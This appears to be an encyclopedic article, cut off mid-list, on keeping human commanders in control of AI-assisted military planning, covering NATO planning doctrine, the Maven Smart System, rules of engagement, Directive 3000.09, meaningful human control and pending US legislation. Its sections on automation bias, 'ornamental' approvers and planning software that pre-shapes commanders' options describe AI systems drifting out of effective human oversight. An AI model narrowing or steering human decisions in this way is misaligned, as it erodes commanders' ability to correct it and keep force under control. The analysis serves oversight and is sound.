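# Human command over AI-assisted military planning and autonomous systems: how plans are reviewed, approved and supervised

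## How military plans are made and where machines now take part

Human command over AI-assisted military planning means the procedures that keep the decision to use force with commanders as software does more of the work leading up to it. Armed forces use such software to merge intelligence, rank possible targets, draft battle plans and direct groups of unmanned aircraft, vehicles and boats. Law and policy leave the decision to use force with people. The subject covers ordinary staff work as well as robotics. Its questions include who may approve a plan, what that person sees beforehand, who checks the plan, and whether anyone can stop the mission once it has begun.

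Soldiers call all this command and control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) cite NATO's definition of the term, which covers commanders' authority and activities in directing forces and making sure orders are carried out. They argue that AI has moved from being a tool inside single weapons to being part of how headquarters plan and run whole operations.

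### The planning sequence

Western armed forces follow much the same planning sequence, whether or not they use software. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out seven steps. The commander directs the work, and a planning group from the staff does most of the analysis and drafting.

1. Initiation. A higher headquarters sends a directive. The group works out how much time it has and reviews what it knows about the area and the people in it. The commander then issues first guidance, including the legal framework and any known limits. Where headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the available time to reach its decisions, so that subordinates have time to plan too.
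2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the mission requires, what it rules out, and what the planners must assume because they do not know. The commander takes part in person and validates the result. Out of this step comes the first version of the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve and why, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. NATO requires the intent to respect the law and to address the protection of civilians clearly.
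3. Developing courses of action. A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out the mission. The group first estimates what the adversary is most likely to do and what would be most dangerous, then drafts its own options. It repairs or drops any that are infeasible, too costly for what they achieve, incomplete, unsuited to the mission, or too similar to another option to offer a real choice. The commander sees the drafts early and can strike, add or change them.
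4. Analysis. The staff works out forces and timings, and if time allows it plays each option as a wargame, in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. Specialists assess each cycle and a referee settles the conclusions. NATO cautions that a wargame neither validates nor invalidates an option; its findings are data points about risk and opportunity.
5. Comparison. The group scores the options against selection criteria that the commander set earlier, and recommends one.
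6. Decision. The commander can accept an option, accept it with changes, merge two or more, or order a new one. NATO expects the commander to explain the choice, including the risks accepted.
7. Plan development. The staff turns the chosen option into a concept of operations, which goes to the higher commander for approval, and then into a full operation plan. It also requests rules of engagement, the orders that say when, where and against whom force may be used, and who may permit it.

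After an option is chosen, an authorised person must still give permission to execute the plan, a step called mission approval. The staff continues to revise the plan after approval as circumstances change.

The US Army teaches a similar sequence. Its handbook for staffs, *Military Decision-Making Process*, warns that the method is more than a box-ticking exercise and needs an involved commander and a staff that has mastered it. This applies whether or not the staff uses software.

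The legal adviser is a lawyer who advises the commander but does not make the decisions. NATO calls legal advice "a key part of the planning process", and legal questions come up throughout planning. At initiation, the adviser helps identify the applicable law. During mission analysis, the adviser helps identify the limits set by treaties, the mandate and national caveats (restrictions a country places on the use of its own troops). Later, the adviser checks the options and the final plan against the law of armed conflict and helps draft the request for rules of engagement.

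American military lawyers also scrutinise target lists long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command keeps a list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours. This recheck is a form of target vetting, which means checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. It did not prevent the US strike on a school at Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

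### Planning without a shared room

A traditional planning staff works in one headquarters, where its members hear the same briefing, argue over the same map and can see who is unconvinced. Members of a virtual planning group work from several places in a shared digital workspace. Increasingly, some of those members are software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without an instruction for each step. "Virtual planning group" is a descriptive phrase rather than a doctrinal term.

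NATO's nearest equivalent is collaborative planning, in which two or more levels of command plan together continuously over shared information systems. According to the doctrine, this is fast and lets subordinate commanders contribute ideas that the senior staff missed. The risks listed in the doctrine are groupthink, too much information, micromanagement, and confusion among subordinates when a fast-moving situation forces changes to the plan.

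Software agents also make it harder for a commander to judge how reliable an estimate is. In person, the commander can ask the officer who wrote it how sure he is and see whether he hesitates. In a shared digital workspace, the commander may see only the finished product, with little sign of which people or software produced each part. However, the workspace can keep a record of every change, which a conversation over a map does not.

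### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes three uses. The software can describe a situation by combining data from many sensors in one display, predict what comes next by finding patterns in past data and assigning probabilities, or prescribe by recommending a course of action. Prescription is the most delicate use for a commander because the software has then done part of the evaluation.

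An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces already use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. Trabucco and Larsen cite similar reports that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can recognise targets, has operated in a fully autonomous mode.

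Rules written for weapons do not automatically cover planning software. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a House defence bill that would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence operational planning and target development.

Human control is harder to maintain when a planning tool is connected directly to autonomous systems. Suppose a commander approves a course of action in a planning tool, and the tool sends the tasks straight to unmanned units that find and engage targets by themselves. Each part looks properly supervised when examined alone, because the tool only proposed a plan and the units are only carrying out an approved one. But nobody makes a decision between the approval and the strike, so the commander's signature has become an advance authorisation, which permits a system to act within stated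 limits without asking again. Nobody has a later chance to account for anything the commander did not know or did not write into those limits.

### The loop, and two rival standards

The usual vocabulary for a person's place in all this is the "loop", meaning the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. Bode gives the standard distinctions:

- In the loop, a person must authorise each release of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list.
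- On the loop, the system can detect and fire by itself while a person supervises, perhaps with only a short time in which to veto.
- Out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks with no human involvement or oversight.

One mission can pass through all of these. For example, an officer may approve the plan, supervise the units as they set out, and then lose the radio link. A person on the loop has less control as the pace and the number of units rise. At machine speed, which is too fast for a person to follow each decision, the supervisor may have a veto but no time to use it. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of units one person can supervise before some go without the attention they need.

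Bode objects to loop language mainly because it fixes attention on the end of the process. A person placed there may be "ornamental", in her word, and give only the appearance of control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and to miss what it fails to flag, which grows under the kind of stress war produces. The other is that people made consequential choices much earlier, when they designed the system and prepared its data. She prefers to speak of agency distributed between people and machines. That seems right as a description, but it helps less when someone has to decide whether a particular approval was good enough.

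There are two competing standards for human control over the use of force. Meaningful human control, which campaigners and many governments favour, requires that a person understand a use of force and be able to direct and stop it, not just formally consent to it, though supporters define the term in various ways. US defence policy on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the setting, and a person can exercise judgment well before the weapon fires. A commander who studies a plan carefully, approves it with sensible limits, and then cannot reach the units could plausibly meet the US standard without having meaningful human control.

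### The Maven Smart System

The main working example of AI-assisted planning is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the American armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and used computer vision to pick out objects in drone footage, so that analysts could spend less time watching it. The present system combines many more kinds of data on a shared map. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among its inputs, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) adds troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains.

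DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration of the system that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. When a user clicks on something on the map, it becomes a detection and moves into a workflow. The software proposes courses of action and helps to identify the best unit or weapon for the target. The user then selects a course of action and moves directly to acting on it, "all from one system", in Stanley's words. A few screens now cover steps three to seven of the planning sequence, or at least a small version of them for a single target.

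Maven began using language models in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes that commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and have the system draw up new lists from damage reports after a strike. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Maven is still officially a decision-support system, because officers supposedly review every target before a strike order.

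It is an open question whether Maven will remain a platform that shares information or become one that exercises command and control. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that these are "two fundamentally different things" (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). In the directive, a memo of 9 March 2026, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own budget line, by the end of September. He also put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.

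Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that the new status signals to the services that they must handle training and maintenance, and that there had been no formal training until then. The lack of formal training is a little alarming given how fast the system had already spread. The 2024 contract was meant for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at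 every level.

Not all of these people plan strikes. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems and now also supports logistics and budgeting. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. It is not clear from this figure how many of those targets the software proposed, or how long anyone spent looking at each.

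The office that supports Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts want the office to share more with the public, as it did under its old name.

Other armed forces have comparable tools. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the command that runs its operations. Trabucco and Larsen write that AI-driven platforms in Ukraine turn sensor and signal data into targeting suggestions in real time and forecast logistics needs. Israel uses Gospel, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data to speed up targeting decisions, and Lavender, which uses patterns of behaviour to search for suspected combatants. China's armed forces officially aim for "intelligentised" warfare, their term for operations built around AI, but much less is public about the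 tools their headquarters use.

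## Deciding who may approve what

A commander who uses Maven to approve a strike is exercising authority that someone else granted earlier. Before any plan exists, governments and senior headquarters decide which uses of force a mission allows, which officer may approve each of them, and which decisions governments keep for themselves. Planning software doesn't formally change this, but it makes unclear authority a bigger problem, because a headquarters that hits hundreds of targets a day has no time to work out who should have approved one of them.

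### Rules of engagement and delegation

Rules of engagement come from the highest levels of authority. In NATO, a commander requests them and the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, authorises them. In the United States, the defence secretary approves a standing set, and commanders ask for additions as a mission requires. A rule can restrict a weapon, an area or a class of target, or specify the rank of the officer who must agree. The rules must stay within the law and are usually much stricter, because governments also worry about escalation, allies and public opinion.

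An action that the rules of engagement don't mention can be allowed under one set of rules and prohibited under another. Under the US standing rules, a commander may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic that no superior has restricted, while NATO's rules work more as a list of permissions. A coalition that loads both sets into one planning tool has to specify which convention applies to which forces.

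An officer with approval authority can pass it to a subordinate, attach conditions to it, or keep it. The level of approval required generally rises with the expected harm to civilians and the political sensitivity of the target. In a coalition, each country normally has a representative who can refuse a mission on behalf of its own forces.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a six-step US targeting cycle in which the commander decides after target development and capabilities analysis, which matches weapons to targets, and before execution. Software now does much of the work in the two steps before the decision, so it shapes the options the commander considers.

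Commanders cannot delegate everything. US Army doctrine allows them to delegate authority but not responsibility, so an officer who delegates a decision still answers for how the subordinate makes it. Nobody can delegate authority they do not hold. Nobody can pass a legal duty to a machine either, because the Pentagon's law of war manual places an attacker's duties on persons, not weapons. Congress has also limited what contractors may decide. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the fiscal 2026 defence act that treats the decision to engage a target in missile defence as an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or the armed forces may perform.

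Software permissions do not confer command authority, though the two are easily confused. Having an account on Maven, for example, does not give someone the right to approve anything. Whoever configures such a system should base access to the approval button on the written delegation, and update that access on the day the delegation changes.

### The law that binds the approver

Most of the law governing attacks is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined it but accepts its core rules on attacks as binding customary law. The treaty requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to take precautions, which covers the staff officers who run the planning software as well as the commander who approves the attack.

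Distinction means directing force only at fighters and military objectives, and treating a person as a civilian when in doubt. A software label does not remove that doubt. Suppose an area has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, and a tool finds 95% of the military ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It will flag 95 military buildings and 198 civilian ones. About two in three flags will be wrong, even though the maker can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. An approver therefore needs to know how often flags are right in that area, and needs evidence from an independent source before treating a flag as an identification.

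Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can help estimate the harm, for instance by calculating how many people are likely to be in a building at a given hour. The advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, and there is no agreed way to weigh it against the harm. If a tool shows a single proportionality score, its designers chose how to weigh the two. The approver should find out what weighting they chose or disregard the score.

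Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which means doing everything practicable to verify the target, choosing means that keep civilian harm low, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Faster software arguably makes this duty more demanding. If a staff can produce a plan in ten minutes instead of three hours, it can use some of the saved time for checking, unless the enemy's movements force it to act sooner. An officer who uses all of that time for additional strikes will struggle to argue that another check was not feasible. The duty to cancel is also hard to fulfil when nobody can reach the unit, so the approver has to set limits on place, time and target before launch.

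Legal review of new weapons comes earlier still. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but, DiNapoli writes, sees no legal duty to review new "means and methods", so planning software tends to escape review. He gives the example of a US demonstration in 2020 that linked three tools. TITAN merged sensor data, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired targets with weapons. Together they did nearly everything short of firing, but Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of them is a weapon system.

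An approver should not assume that a lawyer has ever examined the tool, and any past review may be out of date. When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model in Maven with other companies' models, experience with the old model's errors became a poor guide to the new models' errors.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew of them, or had reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine applies poorly to software because a program cannot commit a crime. If a program mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. Commanders remain liable for their own decisions to attack, however, and what they know about the tool affects that liability. A commander who keeps using it unchanged after reports that it confuses buses with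 launchers is in a much worse legal position than before the first mistake.

Courts judge these decisions by the standard of the "reasonable commander", without hindsight. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For machine output, the important part of this test is "reasonable use". If an approver could have seen the date of a satellite image with one click, that information was available, even if nobody clicked. There is very little case law on relying on AI recommendations, so nobody can tell an approver exactly how much checking a court would expect.

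### A worked allocation

The table below illustrates how a headquarters might assign authority to approve five kinds of action. It does not describe any country's practice. The potential harm determines the starting level of authority, and the decision moves to a higher level if the result would be irreversible. When time is short, a person makes the decision earlier.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time available | Who approves |
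|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute unarmed surveillance drones | Low: a lost drone or a gap in coverage | Yes | Minutes | Duty officer, or the software inside an area the duty officer has set |
| Jam a military radio network for an hour | Moderate: may cut off local emergency services | Mostly | Hours | Unit commander, after signals and legal advice |
| Intercept missiles approaching a base | High: the object may be an airliner, and failing to fire may also kill | No | Seconds | Air defence commander, in advance and for narrowly defined objects, with an operator able to halt firing |
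| Strike a vehicle found during a mission | High | No | Minutes | Officer with delegated strike authority for that area, one target at a time |
| Strike a depot beside housing, planned in advance | Very high | No | Days | Joint force commander or above, after legal advice and fresh target vetting |

A mistaken strike on the vehicle could kill as many people as one on the depot, but a more junior officer decides because the vehicle may be gone before a general can be reached. The junior officer's authority should therefore be narrow, for example covering only vehicles on open roads away from buildings. In any other case, the request goes to a more senior officer, and the strike does not go ahead if time runs out. In missile defence, the default should be to intercept if time runs out, because doing nothing may also kill people.

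Mislabelling a target can also bypass the scheme, whether or not anyone intends it. If the software or a hurried analyst marks a depot as "time-sensitive", the officer on shift makes a decision that belonged with the joint force commander. Somebody should have to record why the target could not wait.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. A weapon should complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should break off or get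 further input from an operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon, under the directive, engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous one selects for itself, and this triggers the senior review:

1. The service that wants the weapon checks whether an exemption applies. Exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, and also certain defences that an operator supervises, such as those that protect a base or ship from fast incoming attacks.
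2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve.
3. Before fielding, there is a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By this stage the service should be able to show test results, training and a legal review.
4. In cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the defence committees of Congress with their rationale and expected duration, which Toh calls a small but critical step.

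These officials approve a type of weapon and do not review individual missions. A weapon can pass every review and still be the wrong one to use in a particular town, so the mission commander has to make that judgment. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover most planning software.

The usual complaint is about the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment has long lacked a clear definition. US officials defend the flexibility by arguing that the right level differs between, say, a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting vehicles. That is a fair reason to let the level vary, but without a minimum, a reviewer has no standard for failing a system.

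The 2023 update was still the latest in June 2026, when lawmakers were trying to order another, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. There was no consensus on how far a revision should go. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

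### The case for meaningful human control

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would go further. He wants the Pentagon to stop describing the human role in terms of loops and to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in target development, selection and engagement.

He objects to the loop partly because a person's place in it depends on how one draws it. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them. One could say the pilot is in the loop, or merely on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The label also sets no minimum quality of oversight, since a bored operator is as much in the loop as an attentive one.

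DiNapoli then compares four definitions of meaningful human control that outside organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. The definitions overlap heavily on information and understanding, and three of them require the ability to intervene once an attack is under way. He rejects that requirement as too narrow and at odds with what states do, since at least 30 countries already operate autonomous or semi-autonomous defensive systems. His own baseline is that control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

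Requiring people to understand a system rules out cases where they only appear to control it. Suppose an analyst is ordered to list ten priority targets and has an AI platform generate them. She has some control over the output because she writes the request, but if she has no idea how the platform arrived at those ten, she has little.

The best part of this proposal is its scope, since it would cover TITAN, Prometheus and FIRESTORM, which the directive does not. Dropping the power to stop is harder to accept, because a commander who approves a careful plan and then cannot reach the units would pass DiNapoli's test but fail that of most campaigners. "Understand" also needs a definition at least as much as "appropriate" does, because it could be read so strictly that nobody understands a large language model or so loosely that everybody who has attended the training course does.

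The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" as a standard in international talks. DiNapoli thinks it has at times interpreted "control" too narrowly, as manual control, and that the Pentagon already applies something like his standard, though in a disjointed way. If he is right, adopting his standard would change Pentagon practice less than US diplomats fear or campaigners hope.

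### What Congress might require

Congress took up the definition problem in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the text keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then spells out what a system must provide:

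- supervision by human operators, and a way for them to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- operation in compliance with international law and the rules of engagement

The text would also write the directive's review process into law, set testing criteria, create a repository for incidents, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee nonetheless largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

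Much of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft. A version of that bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the Pentagon categorise each autonomous weapon or AI capability by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to its own personnel and to civilians. This comes closer to answering the critics than the phrase about ultimate responsibility does, because an approver can look up a system's category.

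Other bills would go beyond weapons that fire by themselves. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems whose AI recommends targets or courses of action, and calls for accountable individuals for each system. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9729, that would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each such use of force. Splitting the role is sensible because the officer who authorises a mission is often asleep or busy when it needs to be stopped.

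The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would have the Pentagon revise Directive 3000.09 to cover planning software. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favoured oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the tools improve. His worry seems justified, given that the Pentagon took just over ten years to update its own directive.

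None of this was law in early December 2026. A motion to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026); such motions need 60. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day. The June language on human judgment may have changed during the negotiations. Until a bill passes, the 2023 directive still applies.

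### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is changing who runs its unmanned forces. On 30 September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

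Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The Senate committee's draft would permit a similar body, called Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. If Congress does not pass legislation, however, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

It is not yet clear how the new command will affect mission approval. The memo's mission statement is mostly about building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which would leave strike decisions with the regional commanders. But suppose the new command supplies a group of drones, writes their software settings and provides the operators, while a regional commander approves the mission. If the drones hit the wrong target, each headquarters can blame the other. The two commands should agree in writing who can change the settings during an operation and who can stop the operation.

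### British, NATO and UN positions

British policy rests on a 2022 paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in which the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American one. A 2024 ministry directive, JSP 936, makes the policy somewhat more concrete by requiring defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

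NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most useful to someone approving a mission, because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the principles cover AI in general, including planning tools. They leave each ally to assign approval levels for its own forces, so a NATO commander may have two national contingents flying the same drone under different approval rules.

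Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has worked on draft elements that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. It was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by that year. The group works by consensus, so any major military power can block a text. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in December 2026, and a new one would bind only the states that ratified it. For now, a commander's obligations come from the existing law of attack and from national policy.

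### Whether a supplier may set limits

The company that makes the software is outside the chain of command but can still affect what commanders can do with it. This influence led to a legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might endanger defence systems.

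The government's central argument was that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This argument reflects a valid concern about command, because elected leaders and the officers under them, not vendors, answer for the use of force. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will do what the plan assumes.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing in part that it was retaliation for the company's speech. There is also a practical case for the company's limits, since the maker of a model may know better than the buyer where it fails. Sellers often attach conditions to products. A customer who dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did, which is a considerably smaller step than labeling the seller a security risk.

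The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about influence over the models. *The Next Web* reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on the 13th to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

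Neither ruling decides who should set the limits on military AI. The government may well be right that a private company should not set them, but that argument is more persuasive when public rules do so instead, and the rules for planning software are still mostly in draft. A headquarters that depends on a commercial model should in any case read the contract before the operation. It needs to know what the supplier forbids, whether the supplier can change or withdraw the model, and how the staff would keep planning without it.

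## Telling the planning software what the commander wants

Once a headquarters has decided who may approve a plan, someone has to tell the software what the plan is for. Staff officers may type this in as an order, pick it from menus, or leave the supplier's defaults in place. Their choice shapes every option the commander later sees, so a commander who gets involved only when the options appear has missed a large part of the decision.

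### Why approval at the end comes too late

Suppose planning software has been directing surveillance drones since dawn. It is set to favour areas with recent enemy activity, so it has sent most of them north. By mid-afternoon the staff knows a lot about the north and little about the south, and no drone could reach the south before dark. The software then offers three courses of action, all in the north. The commander can reject them, but a southern operation would now start with poor information and no drones overhead, even though nobody decided against the south.

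Annett and Giordano (2026) begin *Synthesized Command & Control*, an essay for Breaking Defense, with a problem in the usual safeguard that no machine may use lethal force without human approval. They call this safeguard "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time the software requests approval, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the approver's choices. Requiring approval for every intermediate step would restore those choices but lose the speed that made the software attractive.

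Software also narrows the choice by filtering what people see. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose display shows only enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores. He sees an alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the full feeds. Matei and Reed consider this good practice, and they have a point, since they cite research in which extra information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. But whoever set the filter decided what the officer would not see. Matei and Reed also cite a warning that automation bias could invert command, so that the software in effect directs the people.

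Human staffs also narrow the commander's choice when they drop options during planning. However, NATO's planning sequence lets the commander see the draft options early, and a colonel can ask a planner why a route was dropped. Software makes many more of these small choices, and makes them between meetings.

Annett and Giordano criticize final approval a little too harshly. A commander who can refuse a plan can still stop a bad strike, although refusing does not produce an option that nobody developed.

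### Synthesized Command and Control

Their remedy, SYNTHComm for short, is to put the commander's preferences into the software before it starts. The staff and engineers translate the commander's intent into constraints (things the software may not do), weights (numbers for how much each aim counts), and rules for adjusting control as the context changes (conditions under which the weights change).

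Annett and Giordano then write the system's activity as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often a component changes. Slow components include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, while fast components are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), sets the strength of each component according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W to A gives S(f), the system's actual behaviour.

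For example, a group of surveillance drones may have orders to stay on one side of a border. That order is a slow component, so W should pass it at full strength all day. Turning to follow a moving vehicle is a fast component, which W might pass at 0.9 in open desert and 0.2 near the border. The drones would then readily follow vehicles in the desert but seldom do so near the border.

This is more a metaphor from signal processing than a finished method. Annett and Giordano give no worked case or test results, and they use S(f) for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in their diagram's caption. Absolute prohibitions, such as a border that must not be crossed, would also have to sit outside the weighting, because they should not be given a partial weight such as 0.9. The two researchers are now applying fuzzy logic, a mathematics of partial truth, to represent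 control that people and machines share by degrees.

The settings apply continuously while the system runs, so authority shifts from the moment of decision to the design and calibration of the software. The commander also becomes responsible for the constraints, their validation, and the conditions for switching between levels of control. Annett and Giordano do not specify which officer sets or approves the weights.

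The commander has little control in the moment. People can still approve or supervise actions, or stay "near the loop", where the software works within set limits and people engage with it as needed. As conditions become more dynamic, supervision gives way to autonomous response. This is understandable, because people are slow, but it gives the software the most freedom when the situation is least like the one the commander had in mind.

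The Pentagon is already paying companies to work on the translation step. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings in commercial technology, launched a $100 million prize challenge with two partners. DIU (2026) describes the product, an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, as a layer that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads one of the partners, wanted people to give commands in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the programme had advanced by 19 November, but the Pentagon will publish results only when the challenge ends.

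### What survives translation

Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that ambulances can cross, but finds it destroyed. She will look for a ford, because she knows from the commander's intent what the bridge was for. She also shares years of training with her commander and has a fair idea of what he would tolerate.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend mission command to machines. Under mission command, the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate decides how to proceed. They draw on an earlier assessment, which found that the principles of competence and risk acceptance apply to machines. Mutual trust does not, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. The assessment gave a "yes and no" rating to shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, which make up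 most of what a planning group needs.

Software can use an intent once somebody has turned it into four kinds of setting:

- A goal is the result to reach. It survives if the software can measure the result, but the reason for it often drops out. "Hold the bridge" gets through more easily than "so that ambulances can cross".
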